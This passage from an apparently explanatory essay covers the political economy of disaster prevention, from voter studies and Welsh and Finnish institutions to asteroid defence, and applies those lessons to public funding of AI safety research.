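3. Each dollar therefore prevented about 7.37 dollars of damage in one four-year cycle.
4. Adding later cycles, with 4 percent yearly interest and 6 percent yearly wear on the projects, brings the total to about 15 dollars.

These figures are averages, and Healy and Malhotra warn that the next project would probably achieve less than those already funded. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly 1.60 to 13 dollars of damage prevented in the first cycle. Even at the low end, a dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than a dollar of damage, yet the government spent 195 million dollars a year on preparedness and 3.05 billion on relief.

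Relief spending rose in counties that a disaster had damaged, but preparedness spending did not rise significantly. There were exceptions after the most shocking events. The government invested heavily in airline security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Congress provided 3.6 billion dollars for levees and other flood control after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. But public interest faded quickly, even in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30 percent of residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent named flood protection as their top concern. The questions were different, which explains part of the fall, but probably not most of it.

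### Do voters dislike prevention, or just not see it?

Later researchers have questioned whether voters are as short-sighted as this suggests. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 percent wanted the government to prioritize prevention over relief, while 20 percent wanted the opposite. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention, and its lead over relief hardly changed after people read arguments for both.

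People can easily say they favour prevention in a survey, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found that ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as others. They suggest that voters would also reward prevention at elections if they heard about it, but that news coverage concentrates on relief. They also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief.

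Information about a measure's cost and effectiveness seems to affect support for disaster preparedness more than personal experience does. Bechtel and Mannino (2021) surveyed 2,618 Americans for *Ready When the Big One Comes?* and found that people who had lived through a disaster were no more willing to pay for preparedness than people who had not. In experiments that varied what respondents read, support rose when they learned that a measure was cheap or effective. One question described a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage and gave its cost as $2 million, $8 million or $14 million.

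Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, reached a similar conclusion in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. He asked people to choose between imaginary candidates with different records on floods. They preferred candidates who had worked on relief to those who had worked on preparedness. But when they learned that the preparedness had reduced the damage, they valued it about as much as effective relief.

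These studies explain Healy and Malhotra's result differently, by suggesting that voters support prevention but rarely learn who paid for it or whether it worked. They do not overturn the result itself, which comes from real presidential elections.

### What this predicts for AI safety

AI safety research has most of the features that made disaster preparedness politically unrewarding. It provides no direct payments to voters, the public seldom hears about it, and if it succeeds, no disaster occurs. Healy and Malhotra's evidence suggests that a president should expect few votes for funding it. A deadly AI accident would probably lead to compensation for victims and highly visible security measures, and Congress might also fund research in the year or two that followed.

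The later studies give some reason for optimism, since broad support for AI safety rules in polls may be sincere. But Bechtel and Mannino's respondents and Hartmann's voters responded to evidence that a measure worked. Supporters of alignment research have no success to show that is comparable to a town kept dry by flood control.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is an early test of how governments respond. Five months later, Congress had still not increased CAISI's budget, and the proposals to expand the centre all predated the attack.

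That is consistent with Healy and Malhotra's study but only weakly supports it. The attack killed nobody, and Congress had no victims to compensate. Five months was also little time for Congress to act in a year when most spending bills were stuck. After Katrina, it took more than a year to reorganise the federal disaster agency.

### Institutions that speak for the future

If elections discourage prevention, a government can appoint someone to defend it. Wales did this through the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, which created a commissioner to "act as a guardian of the ability of future generations to meet their needs". The commissioner encourages public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and can review their work and make recommendations, but cannot set their budgets.

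A planned motorway near Newport is the best-known case in which a Welsh future generations commissioner may have changed government spending. The road would have cost well over a billion pounds. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed it, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The first minister cited its cost and the environmental damage, so he might have made the same decision without her.

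Evidence of a wider effect is thin. Ten years after the act, Derek Walker, the current Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, wrote in the *Future Generations Report 2025* that "prevention budgets are being cut". More than 200 people answered a survey for the commissioner's *Stakeholder Survey Report* (2025), and they generally valued the act in principle but wanted sustainable funding and more attention to results. Mick Antoniw, a former Welsh minister, complained that the law had no "proper teeth", the Caerphilly Observer reported.

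Official assessments are more favourable. The Senedd's *WQ98173* (2026), a written answer in the Welsh parliament, claims strong evidence that the act has had a positive influence on public decisions. Such influence does not necessarily mean more funding, and the answer's examples include training in long-term thinking and Wales's international reputation. In March 2026 a cross-party committee published a review of how the act works and how to strengthen it, according to Business News Wales' *People of Wales Must Help Shape Next Chapter of Future Generations Act* (2026).

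Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993. Its 17 members study long-term trends and technology and respond to a report on the future that the government writes once each parliamentary term. The committee does not normally handle bills or decide spending, so it can affect the budget only by persuading other politicians, and it is hard to trace any particular spending to its work.

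Finland entered the Covid-19 pandemic with large stocks of masks and medical supplies because its National Emergency Supply Agency keeps reserves for crises and pays for them from a levy on fuels and electricity. The practice goes back to the Cold War, when Finns had recent memories of war and shortages. An annual levy protects spending on preparedness better than an adviser who has to argue for it in each budget. An AI safety commissioner without money or powers would probably change little.

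### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids strike by counting craters and the objects still in orbit. An object 140 metres wide hits Earth about once every 20,000 years, and one a kilometre wide about once every several hundred thousand years. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so nobody can offer the same kind of evidence to members of Congress who doubt the risk.

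Progress is also harder to measure in AI safety than in asteroid defence. Once astronomers have found 95 percent of large asteroids and none is on course to hit Earth, most of the risk from large asteroids has gone. AI researchers cannot say what share of dangerous behaviours they have found, because they don't know how many there are, and the next model may have new ones. They also cannot run a test like DART, NASA's asteroid deflection mission, on a system more capable than people until someone builds one. Congress could still set narrower targets for AI, such as testing every leading model before release to see whether it helps users make biological weapons.

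Companies that sell AI gain from building it quickly, whereas nobody profits from asteroids. These companies may lobby against limits and can hire the researchers a government needs, but they can also pay for safety work and change the systems they build. Laws on testing and liability can reduce the danger from AI but not from asteroids, so money is a larger part of the answer to asteroids.

Pandemics are closer to AI in this respect, because scientists and companies can create dangerous pathogens as well as defend against them. But natural pandemics happen every few decades, which gives governments a chance to learn from one before the next, while the most feared AI catastrophe might not give them that chance.

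The biggest difference between asteroids and AI may be how much a delay matters. Large asteroid impacts are so rare that NASA could miss its 2020 deadline by nearly two decades and the delay would probably do no harm. If AI systems surpass human experts within that time, safety research that arrives twenty years late will be of little use.
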